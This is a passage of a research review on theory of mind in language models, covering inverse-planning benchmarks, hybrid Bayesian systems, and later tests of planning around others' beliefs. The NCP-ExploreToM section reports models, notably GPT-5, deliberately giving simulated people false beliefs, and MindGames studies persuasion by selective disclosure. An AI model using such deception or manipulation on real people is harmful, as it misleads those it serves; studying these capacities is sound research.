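*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) contains the closest successor to the IR task, a set of ten restaurant routes. The observer again infers what an actor likes from where it goes, but this time the actor knows where all three restaurants are and not whether they are open. Wang and colleagues marked a ranking as right or wrong, whereas the ideal answer here is a set of probabilities, so a test-taker can get credit for being unsure when the evidence is weak.

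### One route, two answers

The actor walks through a series of rooms. From the first room it can see only the Chinese restaurant. From the second it can also see the Mexican one, and from the third it can see whether the Japanese one is open. In the first study, the actor walks to the third room, turns back, and eats at the Chinese restaurant. The Chinese and Mexican restaurants are always open, but the Japanese one is closed in one version and open in the other.

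If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the route makes sense. The actor walked past Chinese food, so it wanted something else more. It also turned away from Mexican food, so its favourite must be Japanese, followed by Chinese and then Mexican. If the Japanese restaurant is open, the same route is puzzling, because the actor passed up the Chinese restaurant and then walked away from both of the others.

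Suppose an observer considers all six orders of preference equally likely and expects the actor to make any particular wrong turn with probability 0.01. The first step is on the way to every restaurant, so it doesn't change these probabilities. Walking on from the second room is right for the four orders that don't put Chinese first, which raises the probability of each to just under 25%. If the actor then finds the Japanese restaurant closed and turns back, the probability of the order Japanese, Chinese, Mexican rises to 95%, because every other order requires a mistake. If the actor turns back even though the restaurant is open, every order requires exactly one mistake, and all six return to 17%.

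The actor's movements are identical in the two versions, so a test-taker who looks only at the movements will get at least one of them wrong. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did badly when the researchers asked it directly. They gave it 20 hypotheses about the actor that it had written earlier. In the version where the Japanese restaurant is closed, it gave the correct hypothesis a probability of 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have given if it had rated all 20 equally likely.

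The researchers then split the task between GPT-4o and an ordinary program. GPT-4o estimated, separately for each hypothesis, how likely an actor of that kind would be to take each possible step, and the program combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. This hybrid assigned the correct hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. When the restaurant was open, it assigned only 0.3% to the same hypothesis and 41.8% to three others in which the actor had weak preferences or none.

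With ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods for making a model reason in rounds, confidence that the actor preferred Chinese food rose in both versions. When the Japanese restaurant is open, that answer is reasonable for an observer who considers only strict orders of preference, because the actor's last step into the Chinese restaurant breaks the tie. When the Japanese restaurant is closed, the answer does not account for why the actor went to the third room.

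### Dividing the work in different ways

In a second study, Gelpí and colleagues tested seven models on all ten routes and compared the models' probabilities with those of an exact Bayesian model. Each cell below gives the correlation between the two, followed in brackets by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| | Model estimates, program combines | Model estimates, then combines | Model does every step in one reply | Model told to think step by step | Direct answer |
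|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 (0.015) | 0.97 (0.011) | 0.80 (0.042) | 0.26 (0.109) | 0.22 (0.112) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 (0.022) | 0.92 (0.022) | 0.61 (0.075) | −0.03 (0.223) | −0.10 (0.214) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 (0.068) | 0.52 (0.086) | 0.13 (0.168) | −0.09 (0.180) | −0.10 (0.150) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 (0.107) | −0.06 (0.173) | no result | no result | no result |
| Mixtral | 0.64 (0.087) | 0.24 (0.161) | 0.04 (0.145) | 0.02 (0.135) | 0.06 (0.116) |
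| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 (0.113) | −0.02 (0.212) | 0.17 (0.277) | −0.21 (0.234) | −0.15 (0.211) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 (0.105) | 0.30 (0.122) | 0.04 (0.127) | 0.04 (0.126) | −0.11 (0.140) |

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. No model's direct answers correlated significantly with the exact ones, and a general instruction to think step by step didn't change that.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had different problems. Once GPT-4o had its own estimates in a table, it could apply Bayes' rule about as well as the program, and it reached a correlation of 0.80 even when it had to follow the whole procedure in one reply. Its direct answers were poor because it didn't work through the hypotheses this way unless told to. GPT-3.5 made usable estimates, but its correlation fell from 0.62 to about zero when it had to combine them itself.

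The researchers collected no human answers for these routes. They argue that people's answers would probably be close to the exact model's, because people's judgements matched a similar model in earlier food-truck experiments.

They also tried a case with no fixed list of foods. Carol is planning a surprise party for her colleague Alice and uses Alice's lunches to work out which restaurant to book. Alice chooses Thai food once. At her other meals she doesn't get what she likes best, for example because she is in a small town with only fast food and coffee shops, or because she is ill and needs something plain. Asked directly, GPT-4o assigned a 62% probability to Alice liking comfort food, cheap meals or simple home cooking. The hybrid assigned only 3% to those and 37% to Thai or Indian food, both of which Alice liked.

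Bayes' rule explains the difference. If almost anyone in that small town would eat a burger, the likelihood of eating one is about the same under every hypothesis, so seeing Alice eat one should hardly change Carol's beliefs. The IR task never tests this, because its actor always has several trucks to choose from.

### Beliefs, locked doors and tiring terrain

By 2023, researchers had begun to test language models on this kind of inference. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, by Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, introduced BigToM, a benchmark of 5,000 test items built from short stories written by GPT-4. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. A forward question tells the test-taker whether Noor saw the swap and asks what she believes. A backward question describes what she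 does next, but not whether she saw the swap. If she goes back to the fridge for oat milk, she probably saw the swap and knows that the jug holds almond milk. If she makes the latte with what is in the jug, she probably didn't see it.

Gandhi and colleagues consider the backward questions the hardest, because the test-taker has to infer both what Noor saw and what she believes. They found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 showed a pattern of answers similar to people's but was less reliable, and that the other models struggled. Each story has only two possible beliefs and one informative action, so the test-taker doesn't have to combine evidence along a route.

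*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins et al., 2023) used longer chains of action. Its 18 written puzzles are about a game show in which a contestant tries to reach one of three trophies, often behind locked doors. In one, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. People concluded that she wanted the bronze, because she had walked past the silver. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rated silver as most likely.

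The extra-distance formula agrees with people's judgments. Bronze requires no extra steps, silver two and gold eight, so an observer with no prior leaning should give bronze a probability of 0.88. NIPE has GPT-3.5 translate the story into code. A planning program then works out how a contestant would pursue each trophy, and NIPE uses Bayes' rule to compare those plans with what Alice did. Its answers had a correlation of 0.93 with people's ratings, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 when those models answered directly. GPT-3.5 could therefore describe most of these situations correctly even though it couldn't draw conclusions from them. It had an advantage when translating, though, because its prompt included two or three solved translations, while the models answering directly had no examples.

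GPT-4 did especially poorly when the rules were unfamiliar. In puzzles where a key opened only doors of a different colour, the correlation between its answers and people's was close to zero, apparently because it often did not apply the rule.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to pictures. Its system, LIRAS, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight model from early 2025, to write a small simulation of the actor and its surroundings. A Bayesian program then runs the simulation to find which beliefs, desires and costs would explain the actor's movements.

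The tests include the animations from the 2017 food-truck study and a set in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The observer has to infer how much the astronaut wants each package and also how tiring each kind of terrain is, which the IR task does not require. The table shows correlations with people's average ratings.

| | Food trucks: beliefs | Food trucks: desires | Astronaut: value of packages | Astronaut: cost of terrain |
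|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Gemini writes the simulation and answers | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On the food-truck task, LIRAS did about as well as the hand-built 2017 model at inferring beliefs, but worse at inferring desires.

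OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did far better than GPT-4o, which was about a year older. It also came close to LIRAS in a series of picture puzzles in which a player collects keys to reach a gem. In four of the five versions, its answers correlated with people's at between 0.73 and 0.81, about as high as the correlation between two halves of the human group. In the fifth version, where a key could open several doors, the correlation with people was 0.52 for o3 and 0.75 for LIRAS, compared with 0.80 between the two halves of the human group.

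In one of those puzzles, the player walks up and then turns right, towards a blue key. If keys work only once, people think gem B is the most likely goal, because a player who wanted any other gem would have fetched a closer key on the left. If keys can be reused, the key on the right also gives access to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment. OpenAI's o3 instead rated A and B about equally likely when keys worked only once, and favoured B when they could be reused. The other models that answered directly also favoured B when keys could be reused.

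### Helping, hindering and honest mistakes

An actor who affects someone else is harder to interpret, because a failed attempt to help can look just like a successful attempt to hinder. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds 900 multiple-choice questions around this problem. They cover 225 simulated encounters between two people at home, each presented partly in video and partly in text.

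In one scenario, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a bedroom cabinet, but it isn't there. She may have misled him on purpose or made an honest mistake. Shi and colleagues therefore specify some of a person's mental states and ask about the others. Given that Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, for example, the test-taker should conclude that she was hindering Kevin.

Other questions are about what one person thinks another wants. For example, David puts a book on his desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. If she meant to help, the observer can conclude that she thought David wanted it there, without knowing his real goal.

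Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions. The table gives the percentage correct. Each question had three options, so guessing would score 33%.

| | All questions | What someone believes | Helping or hindering | What someone thinks another wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| LIMP (hybrid) | 76.6 | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
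| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 52.8 | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 |

According to Shi and colleagues, most of these 2024 models could answer questions about beliefs when the person was trying to help, but consistently struggled when the person was trying to hinder. A model that interprets everyone's actions as helpful can therefore answer many of the belief questions correctly and still be wrong about Jessica.

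The models also made mistakes about what was happening in the videos, such as failing to recognise a small object in someone's hand, but these mistakes were not the main reason for their low scores. GPT-4o still scored only 53.2% when the researchers gave it a correct list of everyone's actions.

Their own system, LIMP, uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to process the video and GPT-4o for the other steps. For each answer option, GPT-4o infers what the person would have to believe and want, then estimates how likely someone with those beliefs and desires would be to act and speak as the person did. The program multiplies these estimates. Without this last stage of inverse planning, LIMP scored 55.3%.

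Gelpí and colleagues had mixed results on an older set of 300 household puzzles about one person searching for an object. Their hybrid raised the overall score of GPT-4, a 2023 model, from 34% to 67.5%, while people scored 74%. On questions about someone whose beliefs had changed during the search, GPT-4 alone scored 2.7%, far below chance, the hybrid scored 80.4%, and people scored 65%. But when the person's belief was false, GPT-4 alone scored 42.7%, the hybrid only 46.6%, and people 76.7%.

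### Which step fails

To answer any of these puzzles directly, the test-taker has to understand the scene, think of possible motives, judge what someone with each motive would do, and combine those judgements with what the actor did. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. Hybrids can help identify it because a program handles some of the steps and leaves the rest to the model.

If a model fails alone but succeeds when a program combines its judgements, its weakness is in combining evidence rather than in imagining how people with different motives behave. GPT-3.5 showed this pattern on the restaurant routes, and GPT-4o showed a similar one in LIMP. Shi and colleagues write that a language model can write a lie for a character who wants to hinder someone much more easily than it can recognise that a character is lying.

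In NIPE and LIRAS, a separate planning program works out what each kind of actor would do, so their success shows only that the language model understood the scene well enough to describe it. When Gemini had to answer from its own written simulation, without the Bayesian program, it did little better than before, so difficulty with the pictures can't fully explain its low scores. It may have been unable to plan for the actor, to reason back from the plans, or both.

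Most of these tests also supply the possible motives, either in a list or as answer options, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would come up with the right motive unprompted. Alice's lunches do test this to some extent. The hybrids also use more computation. With 20 hypotheses and four steps, the restaurant program collects 80 separate sets of estimates from the model, which may account for some of its advantage.

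Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, looked for the weak step in GPT-4o's reasoning. They asked it to predict whether a man would take fruit from a box beside him or a basket fifty steps away, for every combination of what he liked, what he believed was in each container and what was really there. They then used Bayes' rule to derive the conclusions about his beliefs and desires that would follow from those predictions, and compared them with the conclusions GPT-4o gave when asked directly.

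For the fruit problem, the two sets of conclusions were not positively correlated. In an equivalent problem about a man choosing between films, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs. GPT-4o evidently did not reach its conclusions by working backward from its own predictions, which would explain why a program that does this for it helps so much.

This test doesn't depend on human answers, so a model with strange but consistent ideas about people would pass. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a theory of mind, but the experiment can't support a claim that strong. They read the answers from the probabilities of single words, so GPT-4o couldn't reason first. On the restaurant routes, reasoning in the right order made a great difference to the same model.

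### Expecting people to be too rational

An observer can combine the evidence perfectly and still be wrong about how people behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using records of people's choices between gambles. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a person who maximises expected value would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

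The researchers asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice of highest expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

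People may make the same mistake about each other. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues compared how people and models interpret choices, though they didn't ask anyone to predict other people's gambles. People and models ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, and people's correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from a model that assumes rational choice. When the options were electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87.

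Expecting people to be more rational than they are therefore does little harm to a model's score on a test scored against people's interpretations, since people expect too much rationality too. It may even help on the IR task, where the actor will search the whole campus for a slightly better lunch. It would hurt on a test that used real people's routes and asked them afterwards what they had wanted, since people often settle for something good enough.

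### Learning about one person

In all these puzzles the observer meets each actor briefly before moving on to another. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn what motivates a particular player and use that knowledge in a different game.

They began with the Social Prediction Game, in which an observer predicts what a player will do. Each round shows a two-by-two grid of possible outcomes, each with a payoff for the player and one for the opponent, according to Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction*. The payoffs change between rounds, so the player faces several kinds of economic game.

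Changing the payoffs can separate motives that an observer might confuse in a single game. In a stag hunt, cooperating can bring the largest payoff, but it brings the smallest if the other player refuses. In a snowdrift game, the same is true of refusing to cooperate. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome will therefore refuse in the stag hunt and cooperate in the snowdrift game, while someone who is after the largest payoff will do the opposite. An observer who infers caution from a player's refusal in a stag hunt can predict that the player will cooperate in a snowdrift game.

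Shrestha and colleagues report that the best models predicted players' choices with close to human accuracy, but didn't become more accurate over the rounds. A model can predict fairly well from the first round using general patterns in how people play, but to improve, it has to learn about the individual player. The abstract describes the models only as "several recent open- and closed-source LLMs", so the result can't be attributed to a particular release.

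The second game was an inspection game. In a common version, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Unlike people, the models failed to apply what they could have learned about a player in the first game to the same player in the second. The models could already predict the players' choices in the first game about as well as people could, so this failure is stronger evidence of a missing step than a low score on a new puzzle would be.

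The result doesn't mean that language models can't play an inspection game. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 earned about as much as people did when it played the employee itself.

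## Later tests of planning around what another agent believes

In the IIP task, the actor starts from the conclusion an observer should reach and works back to a route that would lead the observer to it. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 require the same backward step, but the actor conveys something other than its own preference, such as a belief about where a laptop is, a reason to choose one policy over another, or a path that someone doesn't know about. Most of these tests also include a person or program that responds to the action, so the researchers can see whether it worked.

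The results of the later tests at first seem to conflict. In one test, GPT-5 was much better than people at giving characters false beliefs. In another, people fairly often succeeded at a task where o3, released four months before GPT-5, did no better than chance.

### Arranging what people see

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) puts the test-taker in Anne's place, where it has to give Sally a false belief about where her marble is, rather than predict where she will look for it. The paper's benchmark, NCP-ExploreToM, lists conditions that should hold at the end, including what certain people should believe. NCP stands for "non-conversational planning", because the test-taker can't tell people anything, so it has to control what they see.

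In one example, the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room, when it is actually in the reception. The test-taker brings Olivia and the laptop to the break room, then sends Olivia to the cafeteria before moving the laptop to the reception, so that she doesn't see it being moved.

The test-taker can move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers or take them out, and change an object's properties, such as the laptop's charge. People believe what they see and assume nothing about the rest. They do nothing on their own, and they always go where the test-taker sends them.

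Slater and colleagues wrote 24 basic goals, some of which involve beliefs about another person's beliefs. They combined these into 120 goals of one to three parts each, and set each goal in five places: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. Six models attempted all 600 tasks. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so each task had one human attempt.

A task counts as a false-belief task if any part of its goal involves a false belief. The paper gives some of the rates below only indirectly, through differences and variances. The last column gives results for a version in which the models read a story and answered questions about it.

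| | False-belief goals achieved (of 440) | True-belief goals achieved (of 160) | False-belief tasks with every question right (of 440) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 350 (80%) | 88% | 338 (77%) |
| People | 55% | 89% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 (48%) | 64% | 355 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 160 (36%) | 77% | 356 (81%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 148 (34%) | 69% | 370 (84%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 (0%) | 88% | 44 (10%) |
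| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 (0%) | 86% | 32 (7%) |

The two Haiku models date from 2024 and the others from 2025. Only GPT-5 did better than people on false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ reliably from people.

If anything, the comparison favored people. Human participants had done poorly in a text-only pilot study, so in the main study they dragged pictures of people and objects between rooms. They also had to pass two practice tasks first, with up to five attempts at each and feedback on which conditions they had met. The models worked from text and had no practice.

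People and models all did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. To give someone a true belief, the test-taker only has to make sure that person sees what happens, whereas a false belief also requires hiding something. Slater and colleagues argue that even the true-belief goals require some theory of mind, because the right person has to be present at the right time. The Haiku models' results cast doubt on this, because they achieved almost nine in ten true-belief goals but succeeded in only one of 880 attempts to create a false belief. A test-taker could probably achieve many of the true-belief goals by making the listed moves in front of everyone, without considering what anyone believes.

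Slater and colleagues call the advantage for true beliefs a positive signal for safety, since honest tasks may be easier for models than deceptive ones. But the test measures how hard the tasks are for a model, and a model that has difficulty with deception may still attempt it. GPT-5's advantage was also much smaller than people's, at 8 percentage points compared with 35.

#### Answering and acting

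In the question version, the story describes events that achieve the goal, and the model answers a question about each part of the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better at this than when they had to achieve the goal themselves. They could usually follow how a false belief came about but often failed to produce one.

GPT-5 did about equally well at answering questions about beliefs and at changing them, though often on different tasks. It achieved the goal in 74 (73%) of the 102 tasks where it got at least one question wrong, compared with 82% of the tasks where it answered every question correctly. Its answers about beliefs therefore did not predict well whether it could change them.

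Slater and colleagues suggest that models trained to act as agents may be better at tasks in which they have to act. Another possibility is that acting lets a model choose a short sequence of events that is easy to keep track of, whereas a reader has to follow whatever happens in the story.

#### The same goal in a different place

The five versions of each goal differ only in the names of people, rooms and objects, so a test-taker who reasons about who saw what should do equally well in all of them. On false-belief goals, the standard deviation of success rates across the five versions was about 2 percentage points for people and between 4 and 5 for GPT-5 and the three models in the middle of the table. Slater and colleagues take this as a sign that models may rely more than people do on associations between words.

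The difference in consistency between GPT-5 and people may be partly due to chance. With 88 false-belief goals in each setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation across settings of about 4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 5 for people, so people's scores may have varied unusually little. An analysis of all the models together gives better evidence that the setting matters. The odds of success were 29% higher in the hotel and 27% lower at the wedding than in the government building.

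### Persuading with part of the truth

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested models in a conversation game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals are policies on AI, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged AI's safety, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects and the target knows five. The persuader can't state anything false, so it has to persuade the target by choosing which facts to disclose.

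Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target likes safety, development speed and trust, and scores a proposal +1 for each of these it raises and −1 for each it lowers. Based on what the target already knows, C scores 1 and the others score 0. The target doesn't know four facts: A speeds up development, B speeds up development, B raises trust, and C reduces safety.

| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
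|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, the target keeps its first choice) |
| A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Praising A is not enough to win, and disclosing everything lets B win. The right facts to disclose also depend on the target's values. If the target disliked fast development, the first fact would count against A.

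In the revealed condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and likes, and can win with a single message, while in the hidden condition it has to ask. The target is a bot that chooses whichever proposal scores best on what it knows. It answers questions honestly but never volunteers information, and arguments without new facts don't affect it.

A persuader who discloses facts at random will sometimes win. Of the nine facts, the target has to hear two and must not hear another two, and the remaining five make no difference. After n random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

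P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up among the rest. The product is highest at n = 6, where it is 7.5%.

#### What happened when the target's mind was hidden

The 2025 study compared 124 people with several models, mainly OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024. In a 2026 follow-up, Moore and colleagues tested o3, from April 2025, against the same bot and then against human targets. The table shows how often each kind of persuader succeeded.

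| Target | What the persuader knows of the target's mind | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own views | Revealed | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

Against the bot, o3 was about three times as successful as people when it could see what the bot knew and valued. When it couldn't, it did about as well as disclosing facts at random. In those games, o3 asked about the bot's knowledge or values 4.7 times on average and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 times and disclosed 2.5 facts.

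In one hidden game, o3 spent its first three messages praising its proposal on the grounds that it would speed up AI development and raise public trust. It didn't ask how the bot felt about these until its fourth message, and the bot disliked both. In its next message, o3 argued that faster progress would be good anyway, which couldn't change the bot's mind because its values were fixed. A person who won a different hidden game had asked by the second message what the bot liked and disliked.

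People's scores are harder to interpret, because people did no better when they could see the target's mind. Some won every game and others won none. Moore and colleagues suspect that many did not fully read or understand the instructions, and a player may have to track up to seventeen pieces of information. The 22% is therefore weak evidence of how well people reason about a mind they can see. The hidden condition, where people did well above chance despite these difficulties, offers a more informative comparison.

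The 2025 study also varied the hidden game to find out what limited o1-preview's performance. A hint to consider asking about the target's preferences made it ask more often but didn't make it win more. After it read a transcript of a perfect game, its success rate rose from about 20% to 60%. When it had to choose on every turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it reached 80%, about the same as when the target's mind was revealed. Each variant had only 20 games, but the improvements were large. The results suggest that o1-preview could use the answers well once it had them, and that its main weakness was deciding to ask.

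#### Human targets

In the second experiment of the 2026 study, the targets were people who had been told what to like and dislike. Persuaders did better with these targets, especially o3. o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden condition, 51% to 34%, could still be chance (p = 0.10), because there were only 43 games with o3 and 44 with humans. The researchers had to drop 182 of 366 completed games because the target's first choice didn't fit the values the target had been assigned.

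o3 still asked few questions, only 0.4 per hidden game, which was fewer than it had asked the bot. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after each of these conversations and found that o3 and the human persuaders would each have won only 2% of the hidden games.

They suggest several reasons why people were easier to persuade than the bot. When two proposals were equally good for the target, the bot kept its first choice, whereas a person might switch as a favour to the persuader. People could also volunteer what they knew and wanted. The human targets were not simply gullible, since their choice was never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and in 19% of games it was better.

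In the third experiment, the targets judged the proposals by their own values, so a persuader could also try to change those values. When o3 had the targets' answers to a survey about their values, it succeeded 94% of the time. That figure comes from only 18 games, because the researchers dropped 224 of the 370 completed games.

#### A different kind of theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues conclude that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. People have a causal model of the target, know which parts of it are missing, and ask about them. The researchers think that o3 relies on associations, such as those between a topic and the arguments that usually go with it. Associations are enough when the persuader can already see what the target knows and wants, or when the target is helpful, but not when the persuader has to find this out.

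They also concede that other weaknesses could produce the same results. The model may have trouble planning several steps ahead, or tracking many facts or who knows what. It may be poorly suited to a conversation partner that never volunteers information, since most human conversation is more cooperative. GPT-4o sorted the persuaders' messages into questions and disclosures, and its mistakes could have affected the results.

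The results from the o1-preview variants favour a narrower explanation than a missing causal model. A persuader that didn't know how beliefs and desires lead to choices would have little use for the bot's answers, but o1-preview used them well when the game made it choose between asking and telling. Moore and colleagues could reply that knowing what to ask is part of understanding minds. But a model may also fail to ask out of habit, and they themselves suggest that training may have taught o3 to associate long, informative messages with reward.

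### Teaching one missing link

In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked models to act as teachers helping a learner, whereas the persuader in MindGames tries to serve its own interests. The learner walks down a network of points joined by links and collects the reward at each point. It knows only some of the links and takes the best route it can find among them. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, but not which links the learner knows. The teacher then reveals one link, and the learner can plan again.

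In an example from the instructions, the learner starts at point 0 and goes to points 1, 5 and 8, which are worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. Point 5 also links to point 7, which is worth 3. If the teacher reveals this link, the learner will go from 5 to 7 instead of 8 and earn 6.

An ideal teacher would give each link x the value

U(x) = Σ P(K | route) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)]

The sum runs over every set of links, K, that the learner might know, and V is the most the learner can earn with those links. P(K | route) comes from inverse planning. In the example, a learner who knew the link from 5 to 7 would have used it, so the ideal teacher is certain that the learner doesn't know it, and revealing it is worth 2.

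Revealing the link from 1 to 4 might also help, because a learner who already knows the link from 4 to 7 could then go through 1, 4 and 7 and earn 5, a gain of 1. If the teacher considers every unused link equally likely to be known or unknown at the start, the chance that this learner knows the link from 4 to 7 is about 0.3, so the expected gain is only about 0.3.

#### Rival explanations of a teacher's choices

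A teacher could also find good links without thinking about the learner. In the example, the link from 5 to 7 joins the two neighbouring points with the highest combined reward, so a teacher who looked only at the rewards would choose it too. Harootonian and colleagues therefore used many networks and compared the teachers' choices with several models.

| Model of the teacher | How it values a link |
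|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian teacher | Infers from the route which links the learner is missing, then calculates the expected gain |
| Bayesian teacher without inverse planning | Uses only the fact that the learner must know the links it walked along |
| Bayesian teacher who ignores the route | Considers every set of known links equally likely |
| Reward rule | Adds up the rewards at the two ends of the link |
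| Depth rule | Prefers links lower in the network |
| Puzzle solver | Calculates how good the routes through the link are, without considering a learner |

The second teacher would see that the learner can get from 5 to 8, but would miss the main clue in the example, which is that the learner must be unaware of the link from 5 to 7.

The researchers turned each model's values into choice probabilities with softmax and fitted the models to the choices. They then compared the models using BIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They tested twelve LLMs, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first experiment, each run of an LLM taught 40 learners on 20 networks and their mirror images.

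The ideal Bayesian teacher model fit most of the LLMs best. Most of their scores were also close to ideal, whereas people fell into two groups, one that seemed to consider what the learner knew and one that relied on simpler rules. The best-fitting model varied between runs for OpenAI's o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most LLMs also had difficulty with the same networks as people did.

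These results support a claim about the LLMs' behaviour more than one about how they reached their choices. Harootonian and colleagues point out that an LLM could have learned a complicated rule that maps routes and rewards to good links without representing what the learner knows. The instructions also told the teacher to assume that the learner had taken the best path it knew, so the LLMs didn't have to come up with the assumption that makes inverse planning possible.

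#### Hints that help people

An earlier study found that people taught better after an exercise in which they marked three links that the learner probably didn't know. The improvement lasted after the exercise stopped. Marking three links to high-value points instead made people rely more on rewards and could make their teaching worse.

Harootonian and colleagues gave LLMs the same exercises. In each run, an LLM taught 15 learners, doing an exercise before each one, and then taught five more without exercises. On the networks used for these last five, following the reward rule led to poor advice. The LLMs did the exercises properly, marking sensible links, but marking unknown links did not reliably make them better teachers. Several taught worse than when they were given no exercises, especially after marking the high-value links.

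One reason may be that most of the LLMs were already close to ideal, but this doesn't explain why some got worse. The researchers suggest that an LLM may treat the exercise as a separate instruction instead of using it to choose what to teach. If so, a sensible answer to "What doesn't the learner know?" is weak evidence that the LLM used that answer in its next choice.

### Hints that only a partner should understand

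The previous tests involve reasoning about one other mind. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adds a second by adapting a board game in which one listener should understand a message and another should not. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice draws a three-digit code and gives a hint for the keyword that each digit stands for. Bob and Eve both try to work out the code from the hints. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she can study the hints and codes from earlier turns.

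Alice's hints must be clear enough for Bob to get the code right but obscure enough that Eve gets it wrong. Bob can do better if he considers what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs, which Lupu and colleagues classify as second-order theory of mind.

The researchers recorded ten games by human pairs, then replayed them with a model in Bob's place. The humans playing Bob won 40% of the games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, won 17% when it could reason at length before answering, and GPT-4o won 3%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten games, but all the models misunderstood human hints more often than the humans playing Bob did.

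A second experiment asked each model, playing Alice, to predict what Eve would guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from 2024, predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would find the code. She actually found it about 52% of the time. Some models predicted she would find it on the first turn, when Eve has no information to narrow down the 24 possible codes. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference.

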